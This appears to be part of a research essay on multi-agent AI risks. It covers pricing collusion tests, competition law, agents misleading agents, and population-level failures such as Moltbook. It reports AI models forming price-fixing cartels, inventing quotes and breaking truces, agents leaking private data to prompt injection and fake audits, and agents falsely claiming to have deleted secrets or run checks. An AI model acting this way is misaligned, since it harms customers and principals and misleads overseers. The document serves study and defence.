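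Andon Labs has reported that several Claude models fixed prices. Futurism describes the cartel that Claude Opus 4.6 formed, and Inc. quotes Andon Labs on how that model deceived other players. The table also uses Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, and, for Opus 5, TechRepublic.

| Model | Price-fixing | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Formed a cartel | Deceived other players |
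| Opus 4.8 | Took part in cartels, but less than earlier models | None found |
| Fable 5 | Alone in starting collusion, against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Invented a competing quote to press a supplier |
| Opus 5 | Proposed or joined price coordination | Invented quotes and broke 11 truces |

Fable 5 also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

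Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that the company left this training out of Opus 4.8 after finding that it had contributed to the earlier misconduct. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 describes markedly better honesty in agentic work but somewhat less resistance to prompt injection, a gap that external safeguards close in practice. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* gives the missing training as the likely reason for the weaker results in adversarial situations. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 also earned less than Opus 4.7, both alone and in the Arena.

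This comparison supports Anthropic's explanation but doesn't prove it, because two successive models differ in more than one part of their training. It suggests that training that protects an agent from being cheated may also teach it to cheat. That training can't have been the only cause of the cartels, though, because they became less common but didn't stop.

A model's good general record can be a poor guide to its behaviour in a market. Anthropic says Opus 5 is its most aligned model to date on an automated behavioural audit. In the Arena, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Moonshot AI's Kimi. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 has no section on testing by Andon Labs, although the card for Opus 4.8 does.

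The number of broken price-fixing deals is an awkward measure of misconduct, because breaking a deal lowers the price for customers, and the agents that keep their deals most reliably harm customers most. A tester should therefore count proposals to fix prices, acceptances and broken promises separately. The best result is for an agent to decline the deal and set its own price, which it can do without lying or breaking a promise.

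The Arena is a stress test whose prompt rewards winning above all else. A shop might see far fewer cartels if it told its agent to obey competition law and didn't threaten to shut the agent down. In the July round, Opus 5 broke many more truces than GPT-5.6 Sol but finished with less money, about 7,000 dollars compared with about 7,400. These scores give little support to the idea that ruthless agents earn more, though one round can't settle the question.

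### How to test for collusion

A tester should first run each agent as the only seller. An agent that can't find the most profitable price on its own may charge too much by mistake, so its high prices in a shared market wouldn't be evidence of collusion. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it did best in such a test.

The next step is to place the observed price between the competitive price and the monopoly price:

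(observed price − competitive price)/(monopoly price − competitive price)

The result is 0 under full competition and 1 at the monopoly price. In the two-firm market above, an average price of 1.80 gives about 0.7. Cost would be the wrong benchmark there, because firms whose products differ charge more than cost even when they compete.

A high value shows that customers pay too much, but not why. To find out, the tester can override one agent's price for a few periods and watch how its competitor responds. Suppose both firms charge 1.92, and the tester forces firm 1 down to 1.50. If firm 2 then cuts its price too, that alone is weak evidence of collusion, because the most profitable one-period reply to 1.50 is about 1.48, and a competitive firm would make the same cut.

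Firm 2's behaviour afterwards is more informative. Once the tester returns firm 1's price to 1.92, firm 2 would charge 1.66 and earn 41.2 if it cared only about the current period. If it returns to 1.92 and earns 33.7 instead, it is giving up current profit, presumably because it expects undercutting to start another price war. The tester should repeat the forced cut many times and compare the results with runs without intervention.

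Changing one feature of the market at a time helps to separate the remaining explanations:

| Change | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Remove the private channel | Whether the high price depended on messages |
| Delay the public price list | Whether sellers need to spot a cut quickly to keep prices high |
| Put copies of the agent in separate markets that can't see each other | Whether identical prices come from identical reasoning |
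| Replace one seller with a different company's model | Whether the high price depends on sellers being alike |
| Reword the prompt without changing its goal | How much a harmless-looking phrase affects the price |

The separate-markets test is the most important check on Anthropic's penny-exact matching. If two copies of a model that can't observe each other both charge 18, they aren't responding to each other, though customers are no better off than if they were.

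Testers should also read the agents' messages and notes, but not rely on them. The price floors in Anthropic's experiment were easy to see in the text, but in Fish and colleagues' experiment, a search for "price war" would have found almost nothing in most of the agents' plans.

Collusion is harder to detect in a real market because firms keep their costs private, nobody knows the exact demand, and an investigator can't force a shop to cut its price. The German petrol study deals with these problems by comparing sellers that have competitors with sellers that have none, before and after they adopt the software. A marketplace owner can investigate more easily than an outsider because it can see every listing and can delay price updates in some product categories but not others.

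Harm can also come from cooperation between a platform and its sellers. *Institutional AI* cites Affonso (2026) on platforms and sellers that separately learn complementary strategies that exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents. If shopping agents tend to take the first offer they receive, a platform could earn more by charging sellers to deliver their offers faster, and sellers could earn more by paying for this and raising their prices. The tests above could catch this only if the tester included the platform and the shopping agents in the market.

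### What competition law can reach

The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, including agreements to fix prices or divide customers. European Union law covers both agreements and "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination. Under both laws, a firm may generally watch its competitors' prices and set its own accordingly. Parallel prices can support a case, but they don't usually prove an agreement on their own.

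The price floors that Anthropic's agents negotiated would give an investigator written evidence of an agreement. A court would still have to decide whether an agreement between two agents counts as one between their owners, but a firm that gave its agent authority over prices and a way to communicate with competitors would be in a weak position. The agent's recorded reasoning could weaken that position further. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 at one point identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, but later proposed price floors or a division of products.

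The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment made no such agreement. Each firm gave its agent a lawful instruction, and each agent reacted to public prices. If real firms did the same, their customers could pay close to the monopoly price without anyone clearly breaking the law. Fish and colleagues describe this autonomous form of algorithmic collusion as the hardest to regulate.

US enforcers have signalled that firms can't simply blame their pricing software. In a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad, a senior criminal antitrust official at the Justice Department, argued that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. "'The model did it' is not compliance," he said. His remarks raise the standard of care for firms that use pricing agents, but they don't make parallel pricing an offence.

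Public statements about a pricing algorithm can themselves create legal risk. Fish and colleagues quote the law firm Winston & Strawn, which in 2023 advised clients not to disclose information about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might treat it as communication with competitors. For example, a shop that announced "our agent matches any price cut within a minute" would be warning its competitors as well as informing its customers. However, secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to test these systems.

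Regulating the instructions would be difficult too. A ban on telling agents to collude would not cover either prompt in the pricing experiment. A firm that tried both and kept the more profitable one would choose the first, and its records might contain nothing about competitors except their prices.

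## Testing whether agents can be misled by other agents

The vending-machine agents that accepted GPT-5.6 Sol's price floor relied on its promise to keep to it, and Sol then undercut them by a cent. Any agent that reads other agents' messages can be misled in this way, and the harm can be far greater than a few lost sales if the agent also handles its principal's email, money or medical details.

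### Why a stranger's words are hard to judge

A language model reads a stranger's message in the same context as its principal's instructions. Software can label the source of each part, and the model has learned to take those labels into account, but nothing guarantees that it will obey only its principal. A conventional booking system avoids this problem by accepting only fixed fields, such as date and party size. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, argues that agents need free-form communication to handle general tasks, even though it makes new attacks possible. If an assistant booked restaurants using only fixed fields, a stranger couldn't talk it into anything, but it also couldn't ask whether the kitchen can handle a nut allergy.

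Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) recommends training models to treat other agents' messages as untrusted input. An untrusted message may still be true, though, and the agent seldom knows what the sender wants. Suppose an assistant asks a stranger's agent which of two equally promising restaurants is better. Honest agents name the better one, but a share k of agents earn a commission from the first restaurant and always name that one. If the answer is the first restaurant, the probability that it really is better is

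1/(1 + k)

The chance that the message is true is 100% if no agents earn a commission, 67% if half do, and 50% if all do, which is no better than guessing. The wording is the same in each case, so the assistant can't use it to judge how much to trust the message.

### Four kinds of attack

A tester should separate four ways of misleading an agent, because each leaves different evidence.

| Attack | In the restaurant example | What the tester records |
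|---|---|---|
| False claim | A rival assistant reports that a restaurant has closed | Whether the agent acts on the claim when it could have checked it |
| Persuasion | A stranger argues for a worse restaurant without stating anything false | How far the agent's choice moves from the one it makes alone |
| Extraction of private facts | A restaurant's agent tries to learn the diner's budget | Which facts leave the agent, and who receives them |
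| Prompt injection | Text hidden in a review makes the assistant cancel the diner's booking | Any action that the principal didn't ask for |

One attack can serve another, as in the negotiation competition, where a contestant used prompt injection to extract opponents' positions.

### One liar among four scouts

Anthropic tested how well its models detect false claims. In each episode, a listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, in a world it couldn't see. The listener relied on four scripted "scouts" whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decisions, and nobody told the listener that any source might be unreliable.

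The lies are detectable because the scouts' reports overlap. Suppose the scouts report restaurant waiting times, and scout D reports 10 minutes for a place where scout A reports 40. Either could be wrong. If D then contradicts B about another place, D is the likely liar, since it is the only scout involved in both disagreements.

Anthropic compared the models with two fixed rules. The first averages all the reports, including the liar's. In the example, this gives an expected wait of 25 minutes, so the restaurant ranks ahead of one with a true wait of 30. The second rule discards the liar's reports once contradictions with two other scouts identify the liar. The second rule is a fairer standard than perfect accuracy, because nobody can identify a liar before there is evidence. If the liar lies in one report out of five, and an honest scout can check every second report, a contradiction appears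 once every ten reports on average.

As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models' route decisions fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Newer models generally came closer to the second rule. These scouts were easier to catch than a determined adversary, which could tell the truth about small things and lie only about an important decision. A listener that receives a single message from a stranger has nothing to compare it with.

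### A fact that only one agent knows

An agent can also be too slow to believe others. Suppose four friends' assistants are choosing between a Thai and an Italian restaurant. All four know three points in favour of the Thai place and one in favour of the Italian. Each also knows one more point for the Italian that the others don't. Each assistant alone counts three to two for the Thai place, but together they know five points for the Italian and three for the Thai.

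In what psychologists call a hidden profile, the facts that everyone in a group shares favour the worse option, and the group can identify the better one only by pooling facts that members hold separately. Anthropic gave such problems to groups of four agents, in scenarios such as hiring and buying property, and ran 400 episodes per model. After a discussion, each agent voted for one of two options. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of episodes, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. Random choice would have given 50%, so the shared facts misled the groups for most models, and discussion didn't correct the error. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

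Human groups often fail here because members never mention what only they know, or drop it once the others seem to agree. A tester can tell these failures apart by checking whether the decisive facts appear in the discussion. If they do and the group still votes wrongly, the agents had the evidence but gave it too little weight.

Making agents more suspicious would help in the first test, with the lying scout, but hurt in the second. In the first test the source that contradicts the others is often the liar, whereas in the second an agent that disagrees with the apparent consensus may hold the decisive fact. A rule of either ignoring lone dissenters or deferring to them therefore does well in one test and badly in the other. Anthropic points out that human institutions make trust conditional. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with an interest in the result but protect a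 lone witness. An agent could likewise consider whether a source's earlier claims proved true and what the source stands to gain. Mythos 5 did best in both tests, so a model can improve at one without getting worse at the other.

### Agents with a reason to deceive

*Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025) gave models a motive to lie and let them choose whether to do so, whereas Anthropic's scouts were scripted to lie. One model played a food blogger, and a model from another family played a tourist who wanted authentic local food. The blogger knew which of two restaurants served it, but earned a 20% commission from the other, which was overpriced.

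Some instructions only asked the blogger to balance business needs against reputation. Three of the four models still recommended the restaurant that paid a commission in most trials when the tourist fully trusted the blogger and both could see earlier consultations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 85% of those trials. Across the conditions, blogger models that chose to deceive succeeded 95% to 100% of the time.

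The setting made deception likely and easy. The prompt described a blogger whom critics had accused of recommending only her sponsors, so the models may partly have been playing the character. The tourist knew only what the blogger said about the restaurants and could not check it. All four models are also old as of late 2026. The result is better evidence that a commission can influence an agent's advice than that agents generally can't protect themselves from lies.

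In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) examined whether a group notices when one member's goal has changed. They used the party game Werewolf, in which two of eight players are secretly werewolves and the other six form the village team. The werewolves remove a player each night, and by day everyone debates and votes to expel a suspect. The village team includes a seer, who learns a player's role each night, and a doctor, who can protect someone.

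The researchers ran 30 games per setting with each of four models: Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini. The village won about 71% of games when all players pursued their assigned goals. When one village player secretly cared only about surviving, the win rate fell by about 14 points on average, though few of the individual drops were statistically significant. When a village player secretly worked for the werewolves, the drops were significant and reached 57 points if that player was the seer. The other players rely on the seer for information, so an agent in that position can do the most damage.

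Players with changed goals revealed their roles less often, but otherwise their public statements closely resembled those of loyal players. Their private actions changed much more. A loyal doctor running on Qwen protected itself 5.7% of the time, while one that cared only about surviving did so 38% of the time. The researchers periodically asked the other players whether someone might be pursuing a different goal, but the players mostly failed to identify who it was. Strangers on the web are in the same position, because they see an agent's messages but not what it does elsewhere. A tester can see both and should look for agents whose actions don't match their words.

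### Harmful and helpful advice on realistic tasks

Tests in games don't show whether agents do better in ordinary work. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six current models: Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to find a safe download among websites with real malware, choose the best of several marketplace listings while avoiding a real scam, or identify which of four code changes fixed a security flaw. An adviser running on GPT-5 knew the right answer. In some runs it tried to help, and in others it steered the agent away from the best choice or towards the worst.

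Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time on average. Harmful advice cut this by 41 points, and helpful advice raised it by 20. Harmful advice reduced success most in web navigation, by 50 points, followed by shopping at 46 and code at 26. Opus 4.8 lost 75 points in web navigation but only 10 in the code task. Models that did well without advice weren't reliably better at resisting harmful advice. The figures for individual models are rough because there were only four web tasks and ten of every other kind.

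The models could often recognise bad advice when asked to rate it. On a scale from −1 (works against the task) to 1 (ideal), they rated harmful suggestions −0.47 on average and helpful ones 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that agents usually fail because they trust the adviser without evaluating the advice, rather than because they are unable to evaluate it.

They tried two defences. One was a warning in the prompt that the advice might be manipulative and that the agent should follow it only if it agreed. The other, a "vigilance harness", divides the decision among separate queries to the model:

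1. The first query reads the advice and works out which action it recommends.
2. The second rates that action without seeing the adviser's words. Call the rating v.
3. The third chooses an action as if there had been no advice.

The harness then updates λ, its estimate of how useful the adviser is, which starts at 0.5. If the adviser recommends a different action from the agent's own choice, the harness follows the adviser only when λ exceeds τ, the agent's estimated success rate without help. These are the average success rates that result:

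| | Harmful advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31% | 91% |
| Warning in the prompt | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

With the harness, both results are close to the 71% that agents achieved with no advice at all, which suggests that it works largely by ignoring advisers. The arithmetic explains why. With the researchers' settings, a first piece of advice with a positive rating v gives

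λ = 0.5 + v²/4

If τ is 0.71, the harness overrides the agent's own choice only when v is above about 0.92. Helpful advice was rated just 0.54 on average, which raises λ to 0.57. An adviser could earn trust over several steps in web navigation, but the shopping and code tasks each had only one decision.

Whether a defence is worthwhile depends on how much of the advice is harmful. The harness raises the success rate by 36.4 points when advice is harmful and lowers it by 17.2 points when advice is helpful. It therefore raises the average success rate only if more than 32% of the advice is harmful (17.2/(17.2 + 36.4)). For the warning, the threshold is 46%. These thresholds give all failures equal weight. But installing malware does far more harm than missing a bargain, so an agent that can install software should use the harness even if most advisers are honest.

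### Attacks on running agents

Agents that run for weeks collect memories, contacts and private files, which gives an attacker more to exploit than a single decision does. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2026 test in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, chat access, lasting memory and the ability to run commands. Four of the six agents it describes ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the attackers were people, but another agent could have sent the same messages.

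Several attacks extracted private information. One agent gave someone other than its owner a list of 124 emails, then the text of nine that were unrelated to that person. Another refused a direct request for a social security number, and so would have passed a test that used only direct requests, but it later disclosed the number, along with bank and medical details, in response to a broader request.

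Prompt injection through a document that an outsider could edit also worked. It led an agent to remove people from a chat server and try to get other agents to shut down. The agent also shared the document with another agent without being asked. It refused the instructions about half the time, but eventually complied in every case after the attacker reworded them. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence of safety, because a real attacker can keep trying.

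Other attacks failed. One agent recognised hidden instructions meant to spread to other agents and refused to publish them. Two agents rejected a false message claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. But they checked the claim by sending a question to one of those accounts, so a real impostor could have reassured them.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures exist and didn't estimate how often they occur. They also ignored the agent software's security advice against giving untrusted people direct access, so a well-configured agent might resist more of these attacks.

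Microsoft Research attacked agents through other agents on an internal platform where more than 100 agents acted for different people. The agents ran on OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5 variants, and had interacted with one another for weeks. In one test, a malicious message contained instructions to disclose the private data of the recipient's principal and pass the message on. It reached all six agents in the test group, and each one disclosed data. The message then kept circulating for more than 12 minutes and used over 100 model calls, which the agents' principals would have had to pay for. Six agents are too few to show how far such a message would spread in a large population.

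In another test, an attacker used three fake accounts to contact agents about an invented audit, and each account vouched for the others. Many agents complied, and one revealed whom it had been messaging and summarised the conversations. Comparing sources exposed the liar among Anthropic's scouts, but here it helps the attacker, because if three of four sources are fake and agree, the honest one is the source that contradicts the rest. Some agents resisted, and one of them noted that several accounts agreeing with each other doesn't prove they are legitimate.

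The attacker could also work through another agent. An agent acting as an unwitting go-between got a second agent to disclose its principal's disability accommodation and medical schedule, then relayed them to the attacker. The second agent never heard from the attacker, so neither its principal nor anyone reading its log could have identified the attacker. To do that, a tester has to trace messages across the whole network.

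### How far the defences go

Of the defences in these studies, Robinson and colleagues' harness has the best measured results, partly because the queries used to judge and choose an action leave out the adviser's wording. The first query still includes it, so an injection could corrupt that step, but that step can only name an action to be assessed in the other queries. In its current form, the harness wouldn't stop leaks, because it was built for choosing between actions and an agent can reveal a secret in an ordinary reply.

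Warnings are easier to add but less dependable. The warning in Robinson and colleagues' experiment improved results by 25 points or more in web navigation and shopping, but by less than one point in the code task. Asking Werewolf players to look out for changed goals barely helped. Fauchard and colleagues also cite earlier work in which safety instructions reduced the effect of attacks but weakened cooperation between agents.

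On Microsoft's platform, limits on the number of actions eventually stopped the circulating message, but only after all six agents had leaked data. Some agents also developed protective habits of their own. One wrote a popular post about privacy, which others later echoed when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research doesn't report how much these habits reduced the attacks' success. It also proposes limiting how far a message can travel and recording what each agent tells the others, but it hasn't tested either measure.

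Testers should compare an agent's account of what it did with the system's logs, because the account can be wrong. An agent studied by Shapira and colleagues said it had deleted a secret that was still in the mailbox, and one of Microsoft's agents claimed to have completed a check that never took place.

Each attack in a test also needs a harmless counterpart, or an agent that refuses everything will look safest. To test for leaks, the tester can give a restaurant assistant some facts that the booking requires, such as a nut allergy, and others that it doesn't, such as the diner's salary. A good assistant tells the restaurant about the allergy but keeps the salary private, no matter how the restaurant's agent asks for it.

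## Assessing risks that appear only in large populations of agents

If an assistant tells a restaurant's agent the user's salary, a tester can find that fault with just those two agents, because the assistant will do it however many other assistants are in use. Other failures depend on the size of the population. One agent's effect on another can be too small to notice in a pair but large when thousands of agents have the same effect. Some damage starts only when agents together reach a limit, such as when they book the last free table in town. The mix of agents also changes over months, whereas most tests last a few hours.

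Four mechanisms can turn small faults into large ones. Many agents can make the same mistake at once, behaviour can spread from agent to agent, agents can react to one another's reactions, and the agents that win users or resources can displace the rest.

### The same mistake at the same time

Suppose 100 assistants each book a table every evening, and each has a 1% chance of booking the wrong date. On average, one assistant makes this mistake each evening, whether or not the mistakes are related. But the number varies much more if they are. Its standard deviation is

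√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

where n is the number of agents, p is each one's chance of error, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors.

| | Errors are independent (ρ = 0) | All err together (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | About 1 | About 10 |
| Chance of at least one error | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more errors | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |

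The right-hand column describes correlated failure, in which many agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model, a prompt or a source. All 100 assistants book the wrong date on one evening in 100, and nothing goes wrong on the other 99. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation of the number of errors per evening to 3.3. A tester who checks a single assistant measures a 1% error rate whether or not the errors are correlated. Watching the whole town for a month could also miss the problem, because assistants that always err together have a 74% chance of making no mistakes in 30 evenings.

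Anthropic has seen agents make the same choice even when they had a huge number of options. When 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same time, 18 created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where agents weren't told what to write about, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. In another group, where each agent had to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents in this group could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

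Two agents picked at random from the 30 would both have chosen "mvp-game-loop" only 35% of the time, so one test with a pair would probably have missed that clash.

A duplicate name does little harm, but Anthropic saw the same conformity in an iterated prisoner's dilemma. The agents could communicate, and they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards. Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs. When one agent defects alone, the others can respond and keep cooperating among themselves, but when all defect together, nobody is left to cooperate with. In the restaurant game, every diner's payoff then falls from 3 to 2 in the same week.

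Anthropic expects more variety on the open web, where agents have different histories and run on different companies' models, but still expects them to act more alike than people would in the same situation. If the 100 assistants were split equally among four models whose errors were independent, the standard deviation would fall from about 10 to 5, and the chance that all 100 fail would fall from 1% to one in 100 million. But models from different companies can read the same misleading page. Anderson warns that one feature of a shared environment, such as a widely used website, could make many of the agents that use it misbehave.

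A tester can measure how correlated the agents' errors are by giving all 100 agents the same 500 booking pages and counting the errors on each page. If the errors are independent, most counts will be 0, 1 or 2. A page that misleads 60 agents will stand out. If each agent gets different pages, the same fault will look like a few scattered errors.

### How behaviour spreads

An agent can also pick up a fault from another agent, through a hidden instruction, a false claim or a bad habit that it copies. Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people that each infected person infects. For agents, R is the number of others that read an affected agent's output, multiplied by the chance that each reader adopts the behaviour and passes it on. If R stays below 1, one affected agent leads on average to

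1/(1 − R)

affected agents in total, including itself. That makes 2 if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the behaviour can keep spreading until few agents remain to adopt it.

A message that its reader adopts 2% of the time looks almost harmless in a test with two agents, but if 60 agents read each message, R is 1.2. A tester therefore needs to know both how many agents read a typical message and how often a reader adopts it. R can also be high in a small group, as in Microsoft Research's test, where the malicious message reached all six agents.

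Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues which found that the risks from bad ideas and behaviour spreading between agents are easy to mitigate at present. He adds that this result may partly reflect the difficulty of simulating realistic spread, because researchers have to guess which ideas would arise and catch on in a real population. He also cites work by Weckbecker and colleagues on "subliminal" associations, which would be much harder to filter or monitor than openly stated ideas. The Papadopoulos finding therefore applies better to messages that a filter can recognise than to influence that leaves no obvious trace in the text.

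In July 2026, one developer's agents coordinated without permission. They shared a task, so this is only indirect evidence about agents with separate goals.

A fault can also appear to spread between agents when they have all picked it up from the same web page. Cutting the connections between agents would stop real spread, but agents could still pick up the fault from the page. To tell the two causes apart, a tester can keep some agents from contacting the others while leaving them access to the same pages. If the isolated agents develop the fault too, a shared page is the likely cause.

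### Agents that react to one another

Feedback occurs when one agent's action changes the conditions that others respond to, and their responses change those conditions again. The best-known example involving software is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to a joint report by the US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, a trading firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

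High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. The price of the contracts fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The selling program had followed its instructions throughout. A test in a calm market would not have revealed the problem, because high volume there usually means plenty of buyers.

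Restaurant assistants could produce a similar rush. Suppose that whenever a table disappears from the booking site, each of the other assistants has a 1% chance of holding an extra table as a backup. The formula for spread applies here too, with R as the average number of extra tables that other assistants hold in response to each table held.

| Other assistants in town | R | Tables held after one unnecessary booking |
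|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 120 | 1.2 | Can grow until the tables run out |

A tester could try to predict this by measuring how often a single assistant reacts and multiplying by the size of the population, but this also multiplies any measurement error. If the true rate is 1%, a test with 1,000 trials has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. With 90 other assistants, the estimate of R is then 0.9 give or take 0.28, which leaves open whether a rush would fade or grow. With 10,000 trials, the error in R shrinks to 0.09. Simulating the town at several sizes and checking whether the number of held tables grows faster than the number of assistants is more reliable.

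Trading programs like those of 2010 react to a few numbers by fixed rules, so an analyst who has the code can work out how strongly they will respond. A language-model agent can react to a rumour, a review or the tone of a message, and its response can change with the wording. It can also notice that something is wrong and stop, as many agents did in Anthropic's experiment with three rewrites of one program. Models usually take seconds rather than milliseconds to reply, which gives people more time to step in. People lose this extra time when agents write programs to act for them, as in the job-queue flood.

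In 2010, the exchange could also stop all trading in the contract, and it kept a record of every trade. Even with those records, the regulators took nearly five months to publish their findings. The open web has no single operator that could pause all restaurant assistants or reconstruct afterwards which one reacted to which.

### When the winners multiply

Selection changes the mix of agents in a population without changing any individual agent. Operators run more copies of agents that earn money, and users switch to assistants that get better results. In the restaurant game, hoarders get better results.

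The change can be too slow for a short test to detect. Suppose 1% of assistants hoard at first, and each type's number of users grows every month in proportion to its average payoff. A tester who sampled assistants in the first month would report that 99% of them behave well. But the hoarders' share reaches 5.5% after six months, 27% after a year and more than half after 15 months. By then, the average payoff has fallen from 2.99 to below 2.5. How fast hoarding spreads depends on how quickly people switch assistants, but it will spread as long as they choose by results.

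If assistants can recognise one another and retaliate, the outcome also depends on the starting mix. In the ten-round tournament, with a population of only copiers and hoarders, copying beat hoarding once copiers made up more than a ninth of the population. Selection would gradually remove the copiers if they started at 10%, but would gradually remove the hoarders if copiers started at 12%. A tester should therefore start simulations from several mixes and let the shares change over many rounds.

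People also choose agents based on what they can see. Participants in Project Deal hardly noticed when a weaker model represented them, so an assistant could gain users by describing its results attractively. Anderson similarly argues that any process that removes misbehaving groups of agents, whether deliberate monitoring or chance events, leaves behind the groups that are most persistent and hardest to detect. He has little data on this yet, but a tester can check for it by recording which faults remain after each round of removals, as well as how many agents were removed.

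### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook gave researchers a large public population of agents with different owners. It opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum where agents could post, comment and vote while people watched. Most of the agents used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to everyday tools. Within days, posts about machine consciousness, hostility to humans and a religion called Crustafarianism attracted worldwide attention.

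Moltbook's registration figures overstated its population. By the time Meta bought the site, it claimed about 2.8 million registered agents, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. An earlier security failure had exposed the site's database and let anyone post as any agent. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million claimed agents. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted roughly 185,000 active agents.

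People had written or prompted much of the most dramatic material. According to Sharma's *Moltbook hype fades as bot-only social network turns out be 'AI theatre'*, MIT Technology Review found that a widely shared post about bots wanting private spaces came from a person. Li tried to estimate the extent of human influence from the timing of posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Three gaps of four hours give 0, while gaps of one, one and ten hours give more than 1.

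Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classifies 15.3% as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1). The rest scored in between. None of the six viral themes he traced began with a clearly autonomous account.

These shares are rough estimates. An agent can post irregularly because of technical problems, and a person can choose the topics of an agent that posts on schedule. Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent needed a new access key. He reports that human-influenced accounts returned first, but elsewhere in the paper he attributes a rise in autonomous activity to autonomous agents resuming before people did.

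Other findings don't depend on this classification. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the first part of Li's data. They posted almost all of these on a single day, often commenting on the same post within seconds of one another. Their share later fell to 0.5%, which Li attributes to action by the platform. Anyone who counted accounts or comments without checking for this pattern would have mistaken the activity of one or a few operators for that of a large group.

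The agents rarely held conversations. In Li's data, 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and when one agent commented on another's post, the other commented on one of the first agent's posts about 1% of the time. The features of an opening post also faded quickly in the replies. Li estimates a half-life of 0.58 replies for threads started by human-influenced accounts and 0.72 for those started by autonomous accounts, so about 9% and 15% of those features would remain after two replies. Only 267 threads were deep enough for this analysis, but the results give little sign that ideas spread far from agent to agent.

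There is better evidence that agents adapted to what the site rewarded. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, converged on each community's norms and enforced those norms on others. Attention was also very unequal. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that activity and popularity followed many of the same statistical patterns as in human online communities.

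Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), which covers 78 days of activity, found no detectable change in the volume of posts or comments around that date. *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis of 24,538 posts by the Brazilian magazine Exame, found a larger change from June, when posting became concentrated in a few accounts. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the sampled posts from June to September, compared with 6% for the ten most active accounts in the viral phase. Three of the accounts Exame analysed posted about every three minutes, although the site's published limit was one post every 30 minutes.

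The site was still running in October 2026 and had 2.92 million registered agents, 214,000 of them with a verified human owner. Posts that mentioned consciousness or existence had fallen from 5.4% to 1.1% of the sample, while posts about building agents had risen from 15.7% to 27.6%. Exame sorted posts by keywords, so these shares depend on its choice of words. Exame also found 651 comments that seemed to include leaked instructions or drafts. Some began with a note that the user wanted a short, genuine comment.

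Moltbook is therefore useful evidence about how a few constantly active accounts can come to dominate a population. It is much weaker evidence about conflict between agents with separate goals. The agents had different owners, but most of them competed only for attention and lost nothing if another agent's post did well.

### Whether safe agents make a safe group

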